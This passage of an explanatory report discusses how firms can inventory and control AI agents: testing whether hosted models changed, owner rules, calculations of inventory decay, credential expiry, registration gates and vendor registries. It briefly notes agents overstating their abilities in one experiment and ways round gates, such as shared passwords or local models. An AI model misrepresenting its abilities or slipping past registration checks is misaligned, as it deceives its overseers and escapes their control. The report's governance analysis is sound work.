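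Suppose one model begins a certain letter with "Thank you" 40% of the time and another 25%. With ten letters from each, the expected counts are 4 and 2.5, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. Chance would almost never produce the gap expected with 400 letters from each, which is 160 against 100. Testers need far fewer answers to each question if they combine many questions.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a test like this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They collected answers from a hosted service and from a reference copy of the model it claimed to run, then measured how far the two sets differed:

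D² = average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers should be as similar across sets as within them, and D² should be close to zero. With an average of only ten answers per question, the test's median detection rate across several kinds of model alteration was 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services for four of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released.

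Those services are from 2024, and the proportion may be quite different now. The test would also flag a service that had compressed the model to save money or added a hidden mark to its text, so the proportion shouldn't be read as a rate of fraud. Still, for about a third of these services, a customer could not have known from the model's name exactly what was running.

Later work found that a service has good ways to avoid detection. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several kinds of test on services that compressed the model or substituted another for only some requests. Tests that used only the text of the answers did poorly at detecting small or deliberately disguised changes. Log probabilities, which show how likely each word was according to the model, gave stronger evidence where a service provided them.

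Such evidence has become harder to get. GPT-6 Astra does not provide log probabilities or let customers adjust the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. A tester who can't reduce the randomness generally has to collect more answers.

Customers of these closed models also have no reference copy to compare with. The insurer could fingerprint its letter assistant on the day of approval and repeat the test every month. A large difference would show that something had changed, but not what. Anthropic could have updated the software around the model without changing the weights, or someone at the insurer could have edited the instructions. Finding no difference would be only weak reassurance, because a test made of written questions would have missed OpenAI's repair to image handling.

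Even so, a monthly fingerprint seems worth having for the few assistants that matter most. It is one of the few ways to detect the first and last of the six changes without relying on the provider's announcements. When it indicates a change, the keeper can ask the developers before the provider, because the developers can check the instructions and tools in minutes.

### Spreadsheets had parts too

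All of this may be familiar to anyone who has managed a large set of spreadsheets. The flood claims calculator might take its repair costs from another department's file, run a macro that a contractor wrote, and import weather data from an outside company. Any of these could change while the calculator's own file stayed the same. Staff also made copies, so a firm might have nine slightly different versions of one calculator, much like nine fine-tunes of a base model. Wesleyan, the British insurer, had to decide what counted as one item in its inventory long before it had any AI assistants to list.

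The objection is largely right about the structure. Spreadsheet inventories that treated each file as self-contained had the same weakness as an AI inventory that lists only product names. The methods used for spreadsheets also carry over to AI models. Perry's scanning procedure followed the links between files and treated anything that fed a critical spreadsheet as critical too. A firm could apply that rule to a base model that several important assistants share.

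The firm can inspect less of a hosted assistant than of a spreadsheet calculator. An auditor who distrusted the calculator could usually open the linked files, read the macro and compare the nine copies cell by cell. The auditor could not inspect some parts, such as the outside company's weather model, but these tended to supply an input that someone could check against other figures. With a hosted assistant, the insurer cannot inspect the model that writes the letter. It can read its own instructions and tools, but must rely on model names, provider notices and tests for the rest.

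An inventory can give shared parts their own entries. Software companies already do something similar with a bill of materials, which lists a program's components and how they depend on each other. Pautsch and colleagues describe newer bills of materials that include models, data and settings. Suppose the insurer has 40 assistants built on five base models. It could keep an entry for each model and an entry for each assistant, with the assistant's owner and a link to its model. When a provider announced that it was retiring a model, the inventory's keeper would update that model's entry and follow its links to the owners of, say, eleven assistants.

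Someone still has to maintain the links. Developers would have to update an assistant's link when they switch it to another model, and if the assistant is part of purchased software, only the supplier may know which model it uses.

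## Agents that people did not write and that may not last

If the inventory entry for a spreadsheet is unclear, the inventory keeper can usually ask the person who built the file, who chose each formula and may remember why. The developers of an AI model don't choose its weights one by one. They can describe the data and methods they used to train it, but often can't explain why it wrote a particular sentence.

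Spreadsheet authors can also be unreliable guides to their own files. Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen (2010), in *Supporting Professional Spreadsheet Users by Generating Leveled Dataflow Diagrams*, interviewed 27 analysts at Robeco, a Dutch asset manager. Of these, 85% said they often passed spreadsheets to colleagues, and 70% had trouble understanding the ones they received. The researchers also watched three analysts hand over their own spreadsheets using diagrams of how the data moved through them. All three had first described their spreadsheet as not very complicated, but each asked more than once where some of the data came from.

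People can find out how a spreadsheet produced a figure by following the formulas from cell to cell. An AI assistant's answers are harder to trace. Suppose an insurer's letter assistant tells a policyholder that the insurance doesn't cover a flooded shed. Its developers can read its instructions and the policy wording it retrieved, and may find nothing that explains the answer. Sending the same request again might produce a different one. They could ask the assistant for its reasons, but that explanation would also be generated text and might be wrong. The most dependable way to learn how the assistant treats sheds is to give it a hundred such claims and count how often it gives each answer.

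An agent's purpose is also harder to work out than a spreadsheet's. A stranger who opens the flood claims calculator can often tell what it is for from the headings and formulas, but the same language model can draft letters, write code or plan a holiday. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, note that traditional rules for bank models assumed one owner and a stable identity between reviews. An agent's purpose can change when someone edits its instructions outside the bank's change process, and its inputs can include other agents' answers. Narayanan and Nagaraj conclude that a list people update periodically can never match the agents on it.

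This is convincing for inputs and connections, which can change during a single task. But the keeper can still record the purpose the owner approved, with the date, and that record is most useful after the agent has started doing something else.

### Who could own an agent

Agents can also start other agents. Suppose the letter assistant starts a helper for each letter to look up the customer's policy, and the helper stops after reporting back. No employee created the helper or knows it existed. At least four people or teams could be its owner.

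| Possible owner | What they know or control | Why they might be a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Requester, the employee who asked for the letter | What the result is for | May not know that the assistant uses helpers |
| Deployer, the department that put the assistant into use | The approved purpose, and whether the work is still needed | Cannot watch every action |
| Platform team, which runs the firm's AI systems | Permissions, logs and the means to stop an agent | Does not know the purpose of each agent |
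| Model provider | The weights and safety filters | Sees little of what customers do with the model |

Providers' own research supports the last row. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's API. The researchers could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered had taken place, or whether a person at the customer's firm reviewed an action afterwards.

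According to Elsayed and Jones, regulators want the deployer to be responsible, not the model vendor. But the practitioners they interviewed said a deployer may be unable to oversee every agent and decision. Some feared agents that keep giving themselves new tasks with no clear human owner to stop them. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. Naming an agent's owner in an inventory therefore identifies a contact but may not settle who is liable for damage.

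The deployer still seems the best choice, with the platform team as technical contact. Microsoft divides the work similarly in Entra Agent ID, a service that gives agents their own accounts. Every agent needs a "sponsor", who is accountable for its purpose and decides whether the firm still needs it. It may also have an "owner", a person or program that manages its settings and passwords. The sponsor is therefore the closest match to an owner on an inventory. An inventory keeper who copied Microsoft's owner field instead could list a program as the responsible person.

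The person who creates an agent becomes its sponsor unless someone names another person. When software creates an agent with no user present, the software has to name a person or group as sponsor. That sponsor could be a developer who wrote the software two years earlier and has since changed jobs. A group would still exist after one member left, but each member might assume that another was looking after the agent.

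The simplest rule for short-lived helpers is that each inherits its parent's owner. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity system in China that links each agent to a verified person. A sub-agent that shares its parent's connection to tools inherits the parent's link without a separate step. Under a similar rule at the insurer, every helper would belong to S. Whitlock, who owns the letter assistant. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assigning accountability to roles or system owners in advance, so that investigators don't have to identify a single decisive actor after something goes wrong. A firm would most need to do this where agents from two departments work together.

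### How quickly a list falls behind

Even with a clear rule about owners, the keeper has to find the agents before they disappear. A simple hypothetical calculation shows how much their lifetime matters.

Suppose a firm always has N live items. Each item has the same chance of ending on any given day, however old it is, and a new one starts whenever one ends. The average lifetime is L. The keeper makes a complete count at intervals of T and does not update the list in between.

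1. Immediately after a count, the list contains all N live items and nothing else.
2. After a time t, a share e^(−t/L) of the listed items are still live. This is the same formula as for radioactive decay, which also removes a constant fraction in each period.
3. The firm still has N live items, so the share missing from the list is 1 − e^(−t/L).
4. Between two counts, t runs from 0 to T, and the average of e^(−t/L) over that period is (L/T)(1 − e^(−T/L)).

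The average share of live items that are unlisted is therefore:

1 − (L/T)(1 − e^(−T/L))

Dead entries make up the same share of the list, because the list also has N entries and each entry whose item has ended corresponds to one new, unlisted item.

| Average lifetime | Unlisted with yearly counts | Unlisted with monthly counts | Interval that keeps the average at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 9% | 1% | 13 months |
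| 2 years | 21% | 2% | 5 months |
| 1 year | 37% | 4% | 11 weeks |
| 1 month | 92% | 37% | 6.5 days |
| 1 day | Over 99% | 97% | 5 hours |

Only the ratio of T to L matters, so the interval in the last column is always about 0.21L. A yearly count that is adequate for long-lived spreadsheets would be almost useless for agents that last a month.

Some agents would start and end between counts and never appear on any list. A firm with 100 live agents that last a month on average starts about 1,200 a year. A yearly count would miss about 1,100 of them, and someone investigating an old mistake might need the record of one that was missed.

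### Whether spreadsheets last five years

The five-year lifetime in the first row comes from Hermans and colleagues, who report that Robeco's spreadsheets lasted more than five years on average and that 13 analysts used each one. They do not explain how they arrived at the lifetime figure. *Breviz* (2011), a later paper on the same research, repeats it but adds no independent evidence.

Other surveys found that spreadsheets had shorter lives. *A Case Study of Spreadsheet Use* (2019) examined the finance and registry departments of a university, which had more than 39,000 spreadsheets on their network. Only 16% of the answers put a spreadsheet's typical life above two years. In *Comparison of Characteristics and Practices amongst Spreadsheet Users* (2008), 56.2% of the less experienced users reported an average life of under a year, while 70.4% of the more experienced users reported more than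 a year.

These results are compatible if important spreadsheets last longer. Nearly half of the experienced users, but only 2.3% of the others, said they often created spreadsheets that became permanent assets for their organisation. An inventory mainly lists important files, so five years could be about right for it.

The Robeco figure may still be too high for this calculation. People asked about the spreadsheets they use will mostly mention long-lived ones, because a file that lasted two weeks is unlikely to be in use on the day of the interview. If lifetimes are random in the way the calculation assumes, the files in use on a given day last twice as long on average as all the files people create. If the files in use last five years on average, L would then be two and a half years, and yearly counts would leave 18% unlisted instead of 9%. Both figures are far below the 92% for agents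 that last a month.

### What the calculation leaves out

A list misses a larger share of items when their number is growing. If the number of items doubled every year and each lasted five years on average, yearly counts would leave about 34% of items unlisted, although the share of dead entries would stay at 9%. Many firms are adding agents quickly, so the table probably understates how many agents they would miss.

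Averages can also mislead when a firm has both long-lived and short-lived items. Suppose half of the live items last five years and the other half a month. The average is about two and a half years, so the formula estimates that the keeper would miss 17% of live items. The true figure is about 51%, because the keeper would miss nearly all the short-lived half. It would be better to calculate each group separately.

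Real counts are never complete, so a real inventory will be less accurate than the calculation suggests. On the other hand, the calculation ignores the changes that owners do report between counts, which offset some of this error. It also gives every item equal weight. A list that is missing 92% of the agents but includes every agent that can send payments might be safer than a list that is missing only the three that can send payments.

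### Agents that finish but keep their access

An inventory entry for a spreadsheet that is no longer used mostly wastes the keeper's time. With an unused agent, the keeper also has to check whether it can still access any systems. Dormant agents can keep their credentials and their access to company systems, according to a security vendor's research reported in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026). If the insurer stopped using the letter assistant but left its account open, anyone who obtained the account's password could still search the claims database.

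Deleting the entry would make this harder to notice. The keeper should mark the agent as retired only after someone has closed its access. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that this takes more than revoking the agent's current credentials. The same paper describes a draft extension to SCIM, a standard that many companies use to open and close accounts as employees join, move or leave. With the extension, a company could list agents in the same system as its staff. When M. Doyle moved to another division, the change in the staff records could then alert the keeper to every agent in Doyle's name.

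*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) favours credentials that expire automatically. It criticises the common practice of treating agents like service accounts (accounts for programs rather than people), which developers often give permanent permissions that nobody reviews. An agent could instead have a lasting name, which would serve as its persistent identifier, and a credential valid for only a few minutes, which software would renew while the agent is working. A forgotten agent's credential would soon expire, but only once someone stopped the software from renewing it.

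Microsoft recommends less frequent checks, with sponsors confirming every 6 to 12 months that the firm still needs each agent, and administrators looking every quarter for agents with no sponsor or no recent activity. By the formula above, a quarterly check would keep dead entries below 10% only if agents lasted at least 14 months on average. If they lasted a month, an average of 68% of the entries would be dead. Automatic rules could clear most of the dead entries that build up between checks. A Microsoft employee described rules that detect an idle agent, notify its owner, and disable or delete it if nobody responds (Microsoft, 2026).

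### Accounts, gateways and bills

Agents do, however, leave better records than spreadsheets. Someone can copy a spreadsheet to a laptop and use it for years without the file contacting any other system. An agent that uses a hosted model has to send the provider a request each time it uses the model, and the provider records the request to charge the right account. Some firms also send these requests through a gateway, a program that sits between their own systems and the providers and checks and records each request.

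A log also records agents that have since stopped running. If a helper ran for a minute on Tuesday, a discovery scan on Friday would miss it, but someone reading the gateway's log that day could still find it. This removes much of the problem in the calculation, provided that the log identifies the agent and the firm keeps the log long enough.

| Record | What it can add to the inventory | What it misses |
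|---|---|---|
| Provider's bill | Accounts and projects that nobody had listed | Free tools, and accounts that employees pay for themselves |
| Gateway log | The model, time and account for each request | Requests that go around the gateway |
| Sign-in log | Which systems an agent gained access to, and when | Agents that use an employee's own login |
| Staff directory | Owners who have left or moved | Agents with no recorded owner |

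Sign-in logs are useful even when the model runs elsewhere. Entra Agent ID's logs record each time an agent obtains a token, a temporary pass to another system. A long gap in those records may mean that an inventory entry is for an agent no longer in use.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered US federal agencies to run an automatic search for computers on their networks every seven days from April 2023. Agencies can scan the network, watch its traffic or query existing logs, according to SecurityWeek. Under the formula, a seven-day interval keeps the average below 10% for items that last at least 33 days.

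The guidance in CISA's *BOD 23-01* makes the task easier by excluding the hardest items, which are "ephemeral assets such as containers" (packages of software that may run only briefly) and online software that another company manages. Those exclusions are reasonable for a search for vulnerable computers, but an AI inventory with the same exclusions would leave out short-lived agents and agents inside purchased software, which are two of the main things it should record.

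### Where the records fail

A log is much less useful if several agents share an API key. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9% gave agents their own identities.

The provider cannot easily separate them either. Anthropic says it cannot reliably group requests to its public API into sessions of one agent's work, though it can for Claude Code, its own product. The insurer would have to label each request itself before sending it.

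Many firms also lack complete logs of what their agents do with other systems. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) covers a survey in which 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49% could audit every action. A complete bill from the provider would not supply the missing records, because it covers the agent's use of the model and not the letters it sent.

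Open-weight models that run locally can be missing from these records. A data scientist at the insurer could download a version of Qwen to a laptop and build an agent that summarises claims. No provider would send a bill, and the gateway would have no requests to record. To find the agent, the keeper would need a scan of the laptop, or a sign-in log from the claims database if the agent connected to it. The main gap is on individual machines. Models on a shared server are easier to find because someone has to pay for the server's expensive chips and the firm can put a gateway in front of the models.

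Purchased software leaves a more serious gap. When a supplier adds an agent to a program the insurer already has, the supplier pays for the model through its own account, so the agent may not appear in the insurer's bills or logs. The keeper has to ask the supplier about such agents, and ideally the contract also requires the supplier to give notice of new AI features.

An agent can also be mistaken for a person. If an employee gives an agent their own password, the claims database records everything the agent does under the employee's name. Microsoft has a better arrangement for agents that work on behalf of a signed-in user, where the token identifies both the user and the agent acting for them. This helps only if the firm has set the agent up that way.

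Like scans, these records don't show what an agent is for, so a keeper who discovers an unknown account still has to find someone who can explain it.

### What to list

The choice of unit can matter more than how often the keeper counts. The letter assistant has some parts that last for years and others that last for seconds. The table below applies the formula to rough lifetimes. The first lifetime is based on the 14% of active systems that US federal agencies retired within a year, and the second on Anthropic's recent model retirements. The formula fits the second less well because providers announce retirement dates in advance.

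| What the inventory lists | Rough average lifetime | Average share unlisted with yearly counts |
|---|---|---|
| A use, such as drafting claims letters | 6.6 years | 7% |
| The base model behind it | 13 to 14 months | About a third |
| One run of an agent | Minutes | Nearly 100% |

Most runs are very short. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code, the time Claude works before it finishes or stops to ask something, was about 45 seconds in early 2026. Turns at the 99.9th percentile had reached more than 45 minutes by January. Using a different dataset, jellyfishresearch measured a median session of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes in *AI Agent Autonomy*. If runs lasted a minute on average, a keeper would have to count them every 13 seconds to stay at 10%. Both sets of figures come mainly from programming, and agents in other kinds of work may run longer.

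The case against listing runs is even clearer for the largest groups of agents. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents that worked at the same time and solved a famous problem about fluid flow. They sent 2.7 million messages and reached the solution 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI also moved its agents to a newer version of the model during the work. An inventory with 10,000 entries would have been out of date within days and of little use to a reader. A single entry for the project could have listed its owner, its dates, both versions of the model and the tools the agents could use, with a link to the logs.

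*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier, so that investigators can tell which of several identical agents took an action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that short-lived agents can have lasting effects. It proposes recording each copy's operator, the person or process that authorised it, its tools, the limits of its authority, how long it is valid, and evidence for reconstructing its actions.

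Microsoft recommends one identity for each "logical agent", meaning an agent with its own role, however many copies are running. It advises against separate identities for identical copies, because they add work without improving accountability, and considers one identity per meeting or document impractical at high volume. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) also distinguishes the logical agent from its current running presence.

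The disagreement is smaller than it looks if a firm keeps both an inventory and a log. The inventory can list the logical agent, and the log can number each copy and refer to the agent's inventory entry. If the letter assistant handled 200 letters per working day and started one helper for each, it would start about 50,000 helpers a year. The insurer would need one inventory entry for the assistant, perhaps another for the type of helper, and about 50,000 log records that nobody has to maintain by hand.

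Listing accounts is a practical alternative, because a firm's access systems already record them. But an account is not the same as an agent, and counts of accounts vary widely. *AI Identity* cites a ratio of 144 non-human identities for every human one, while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites surveys that found several dozen. Both figures include ordinary programs and machines. As with the 18,000 agents at CrowdStrike's customer, a firm can learn little from such counts until someone explains what each item is.

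Permissions are probably the most useful thing to add to an entry for a logical agent. They usually last longer than a run, software can check them, and they limit the harm an agent can do. They can also cover helpers that nobody has listed. Otsuka and colleagues describe a rule that an agent must always give another agent less authority than it has itself. If the insurer enforced this rule, the permissions in the letter assistant's entry would set an upper limit on what all 50,000 helpers could do. Otsuka and colleagues also found that no standard in use can verify a chain of permissions passed through several agents, so for now a firm would have to enforce the limit within its own systems.

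A firm could begin with one entry per logical agent and split it when two copies have different owners, purposes or permissions. For example, if the complaints department started using the letter assistant with access to medical records, that version would need its own entry, even if its model and instructions stayed the same.

Standards may later settle some of these choices. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described identity schemes for agents as early-stage, with too little evidence to judge whether they would work at scale. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asking which facts an agent's identity must include and whether they should stay fixed or change with each task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's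 *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate possible answers.

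## Systems that register models and agents before they can run

A registration gate is a technical rule that prevents a model or agent from running, or from reaching data and tools, unless it is on the inventory. Such gates would leave inventory keepers with less catching up to do. Almost all the evidence on them comes from engineering designs and product documentation, which show what people can build but seldom whether it stays in use in a large organisation.

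### From request to withdrawal

Suppose the imaginary insurer had a gate when it introduced its claims letter assistant. Registration might work like this:

1. **Request.** A developer asks to register the assistant and explains what it is for.
2. **Named owner.** S. Whitlock accepts responsibility for it. The request can't go further without a named person.
3. **Component list.** The developer submits the base model, its version, the fine-tune, the instructions and the tools, in a format that software can read.
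4. **Credentials.** Once someone approves the request, the access system gives the assistant an account that can search the claims database and save drafts, but do nothing else.
5. **Running.** Whenever the assistant tries to use data or a tool, a gateway checks that its entry is active and covers that use.
6. **Expiry.** The credentials stop working on 31 January unless Whitlock renews them.
7. **Withdrawal.** When the insurer no longer needs the assistant, the keeper marks the entry as retired, which also closes the account. The entry stays on the list.

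The credentials give people a reason to keep the entry accurate. When a developer decides in October that the assistant should send letters itself, the assistant's account has no access to the mail system until the developer updates the entry.

The international bank that suspended its spreadsheet project had a rule with a similar aim that required managers to consult the head of IT before creating a new application. But a manager could skip the consultation and build a spreadsheet in Excel anyway. Agents are easier to control because they usually need access to systems that the firm runs, and need more access each time their work expands. Like the bank's rule, though, a gate can miss a change in how an existing tool is used. If finance started to rely on the assistant's drafts to estimate claims, the assistant would become more important without needing new access, and nobody would have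 to update its entry.

Withdrawal also has to cover any helpers the assistant has started. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a security protocol for agents that does this. When an administrator revokes one agent's certificate, every agent that received authority from that agent loses that authority too. With this protocol, the insurer could stop all the assistant's helpers without finding them first.

### Expiry by default

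Microsoft's identity service for agents already lets an administrator give an agent a bundle of permissions with an end date. According to Microsoft, the agent's sponsor, the person accountable for it, receives a reminder as the date approaches and can ask for an extension, which may need fresh approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses those permissions.

This works only for permissions that have an end date. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that permissions last indefinitely and bypass approval when an administrator grants them directly.

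In May 2026 a customer asked whether Agent 365, Microsoft's service for overseeing agents, could require people to confirm periodically that they still used an agent. A Microsoft employee replied that administrators controlled such actions and that the company would consider automating them. Microsoft has since released a preview of policies for periodic confirmation and for inactivity. The default inactivity policy notifies owners after 60 days without use, disables the agent's identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a website that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation.

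An inactivity rule and an expiry date catch different agents. An agent that writes a report for the insurer every night would never be inactive, even if nobody had read the report since spring. An expiry date would at least require someone to decide whether to keep it. A 90-day inactivity rule would also disable an agent that helps only with the annual accounts before it was needed again at the next year-end.

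Frequent renewal keeps the list more accurate but takes more work. Suppose a firm has 100 live agents that last two years on average, so about 50 end each year, and nobody renews an agent that is no longer in use. With renewal every six months, an entry stays on the list for an average of about three months after its agent ends, which leaves 12 or 13 dead entries at any time. Monthly renewal would reduce that to about two, but owners would have to make 1,200 decisions a year instead of 200. They would probably start to approve renewals without checking, as managers do in access reviews.

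### An inventory that decides what may run

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose the most complete gate for banks. They doubt that periodic updates can keep up with agents, so they would make the inventory part of the system that runs the agents. An agent without the status "Validated" could not run, even if a developer had already installed it.

The inventory is a graph in which each point is an agent with a risk score, a tier and a status. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the second uses the first's output or calls it as a tool. The graph can't contain loops, so agents that pass work back and forth appear once for each round, up to a fixed maximum.

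Software reads each agent's configuration file whenever someone changes it, and also on a schedule. It records the base model, tools and declared dependencies, along with a hash of the instructions. The agent then has to pass tests before it can run outside development. After that, three events can change its status without anyone's involvement:

- its written reasoning moves too far from the pattern that testers approved
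- the provider reports a new version of its base model
- an agent it depends on fails.

The software blocks an agent that passes its own tests if, and only if, that agent depends on a failed agent, directly or through other agents. If the insurer's policy-lookup agent failed, the letter assistant would stop, and so would anything that used the assistant's letters. But software can follow only the dependencies that developers have declared. If a developer forgot to list the policy-lookup agent as a dependency of the letter assistant, the assistant would keep using its answers after it failed.

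The tier depends on a risk score:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the harm a wrong output could do, from 1 to 10. A is the agent's autonomy, from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. T is a score for the agent's tools, up to 20. A tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5, one that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and one that takes irreversible actions adds 5. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in tier 1, the riskiest, and those below 15.2 are in tier 3.

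The table applies the formula to the letter assistant, assuming a harm score of 5 throughout.

| Situation | Autonomy | Tools | Risk score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff send every letter | 1 | 3 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Sending tool added, but nobody updates the autonomy score | 1 | 8 | 6.2 | 3 |
| Sending tool added, and someone updates the autonomy score | 5 | 8 | 18.2 | 2 |

Software could find the new tool in the configuration file, but that alone would barely change the risk score. Most of the increase comes from the autonomy score, and to update that, someone has to notice that staff no longer check the letters. If nobody does, even an inventory that updates itself would understate the assistant's risk.

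Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the design only in a simulation, with 17 invented agents, 15 dependencies and no language model. When they made a trading agent fail its test, the software blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. They had already proved that the rule blocks exactly the dependent agents, so the simulation tested whether the software applied the rule correctly, not whether the rule would suit a bank.

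They also tested the monitoring of reasoning, using random numbers in place of real text. The monitor flagged all seven agents that had been given a large artificial change, and none of the other ten. Real changes in an agent's reasoning could be much smaller and harder to distinguish from normal variation. A more useful finding is that a simpler way of setting the alarm threshold wrongly flagged healthy tier 1 agents about 90% of the time. The corrected method avoids this in the simulation, but a firm could easily make the mistake of using the simpler one.

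### Directories and accountability inventories

Many systems sold or proposed as agent registries are mainly directories, which help developers and agents find an agent with a particular skill. An inventory for accountability shows who is responsible for each agent and what it may do. It should therefore include agents that nobody else needs to find, which a directory can leave out. It should also keep retired agents listed, although a directory should remove them from its search results.

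Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, compared five designs.

| Design | Where a description comes from | How others learn of a change |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry, for servers that give agents tools | The publisher submits it to a central catalogue | Applications check the catalogue and keep their own copies |
| A2A Agent Cards | The operator puts a file on the agent's own website | They fetch the file again |
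| AGNTCY Agent Directory Service | The publisher signs a record that many servers can copy | The changed record has a new hash |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Microsoft's platforms add agents automatically | Microsoft synchronises the directory |
| NANDA Index | A short signed record points to a fuller description elsewhere | Descriptions expire, and issuers can revoke them |

Of these, only Microsoft's is mainly for a company overseeing its own agents. Singh and colleagues judged the designs on security, authentication, capacity to grow, and maintenance, meaning how easy the registry itself is to run. They did not compare how often the entries were wrong or whether each agent had a responsible owner. Some of these researchers belong to teams that are deploying NANDA and AGNTCY, so their preference for decentralised designs is not neutral.

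AgentHub, the registry that Pautsch and colleagues propose, is mainly a directory, but some of its features would suit an inventory. Each version of an agent has a manifest, a structured file that lists its abilities, permissions, connections and components. The registry checks the manifest's format when someone publishes it and stores it under its hash, so nobody can alter it unnoticed. A separate log, which people can add to but not rewrite, records when and why each version became active, deprecated, retired or revoked. By default, requests for an agent don't return retired or revoked versions.

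This log would preserve the kind of history that JPMorgan needed for its temporary risk model. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026), which describes a network for finding agents across organisations, goes a little further by recommending that operators be able to trace who submitted an identity, which decision led to its acceptance or rejection, and why.

AgentHub does not run agents, so it can't stop one that a developer has already installed. Its tests so far cover searching for agents. Pautsch and colleagues registered eight agents and wrote 24 requests that more than one agent could plausibly handle. The best search method put the right agent first 83% of the time and took about half a second. Interviewing the leading candidates took 101 seconds and lowered this to 74%, although the right agent was almost always in the top three. The researchers had planned, but not yet run, tests of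 how quickly a revocation takes effect.

### What a component list can prove

AgentHub's manifest includes a component list modelled on the bills of materials that software companies use. Such a list is useful at a gate because software can compare it with what is running. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose doing this with a hash of the agent's instructions. If the hash no longer matched the registered one, the agent would stop until someone reviewed the change. They recommend checking at every use for tier 1 agents, daily for tier 2 and weekly for tier 3. The letter assistant is a tier 3 agent, so it could run on unapproved instructions for up to a week.

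A list's format is much easier to check than its accuracy. A manifest could pass every format check even if a developer entered the wrong base model. Pautsch and colleagues also noticed agents overstating their abilities in the search experiment, and plan to test defences against this. A keeper should be wary of any field that is filled in by an agent or its publisher and not confirmed by another source.

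A list can also leave out the most important facts. The sample record in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) includes an agent's model, tools, test scores, version and past promotions. It has no field for the agent's instructions or its owner, although the paper includes the owner among the facts to collect at registration. The record would help a developer choose an agent, but the person keeping the inventory would not know whom to ask about it.

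### Registries from large software companies

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, released a preview of its Agent Registry in April 2026 and the full version on 31 August, according to Winks (2026). Administrators can require approval before a record appears in search results (AWS, 2026). This approval controls whether people can find an agent, not whether it can run, and a developer who already knows the agent's address doesn't need to search for it.

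Kang and Wang built a stricter process on AWS's platform. An agent starts as a draft and must pass tests before it is approved. Before it can be published, it must keep passing them and a person must sign off. The system retests any published agent that hasn't been tested for seven days and marks it as deprecated if it fails. When an agent is retired, the system removes its traffic and running software but keeps its test history.

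Kang and Wang tried this with six agents for personnel questions, using made-up data. No agent went seven days without a test during the trial, so they changed the dates in the records to check that the system would detect a gap that long. In the first round, one agent scored 0.80 for correctness on five questions, and they recorded it as passing even though the required score was 0.90. They later held it back because it did badly in longer conversations.

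Google's version comes closer to controlling what agents can do. Its registry lists approved agents, tools and other destinations, and a gateway checks the list before allowing a connection, according to Google Cloud's *Govern your agents*. Each agent has its own identity, which can be used in access rules. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* that Google made the registry and gateway generally available in July.

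Microsoft separates the inventory from the access controls. It describes Agent 365 as the place to see every agent, including those with no identity of their own, while its Entra service manages identities and permissions. An agent can therefore be in the inventory without being subject to the controls for agent identities. The inventory can also have gaps, because some older templates for creating agents may not appear until someone registers them.

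Keepers should also check what happens to old entries. Microsoft says that deleting an agent in its admin centre permanently removes it from the inventory. Blocking the agent prevents people from using it and seems safer when the firm may need its history.

### Ways around the gate

The most serious objection to a registration gate is that people will move their work to places without one. An employee can give an agent their own password, or run an open-weight model on a laptop with files they have already downloaded. Even agents that use official routes can bypass some checks. Microsoft's access policies for agent identities do not apply when an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user, because the system evaluates the user instead (*Microsoft Entra Agent ID*). Google's gateway can check only the traffic customers send through it.

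Slow approval makes these routes more attractive. InfoQ (2026) reported that in the preview of AWS's registry, any update to a record turned it back into a draft that needed approval. If the insurer edited its assistant's entry every week, someone would have to approve it about 50 times a year. AWS lets customers turn on automatic approval, which removes the delay but also the human check. A better compromise might be to approve corrections to a description automatically and have a person review any new tool or permission.

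Gate designers can argue that the gate should be next to the data, because it matters less where an agent runs if the claims database accepts only registered accounts. An agent with an employee's password could still get in, so the firm would also need scans to find unregistered agents. Microsoft (2026) has announced such a scan for Windows devices, starting with an agent called OpenClaw. It lets administrators block "common ways" of running OpenClaw, which suggests there are other ways it doesn't block.

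Large firms often use several platforms, each with its own registry. Microsoft says a preview feature copies entries for agents from Amazon, Google, Salesforce and Databricks into its own inventory. This should help someone maintaining an inventory who would otherwise have to check five lists, but a copied entry does not show that the agent passed any check before it could run.

### Owners in name only

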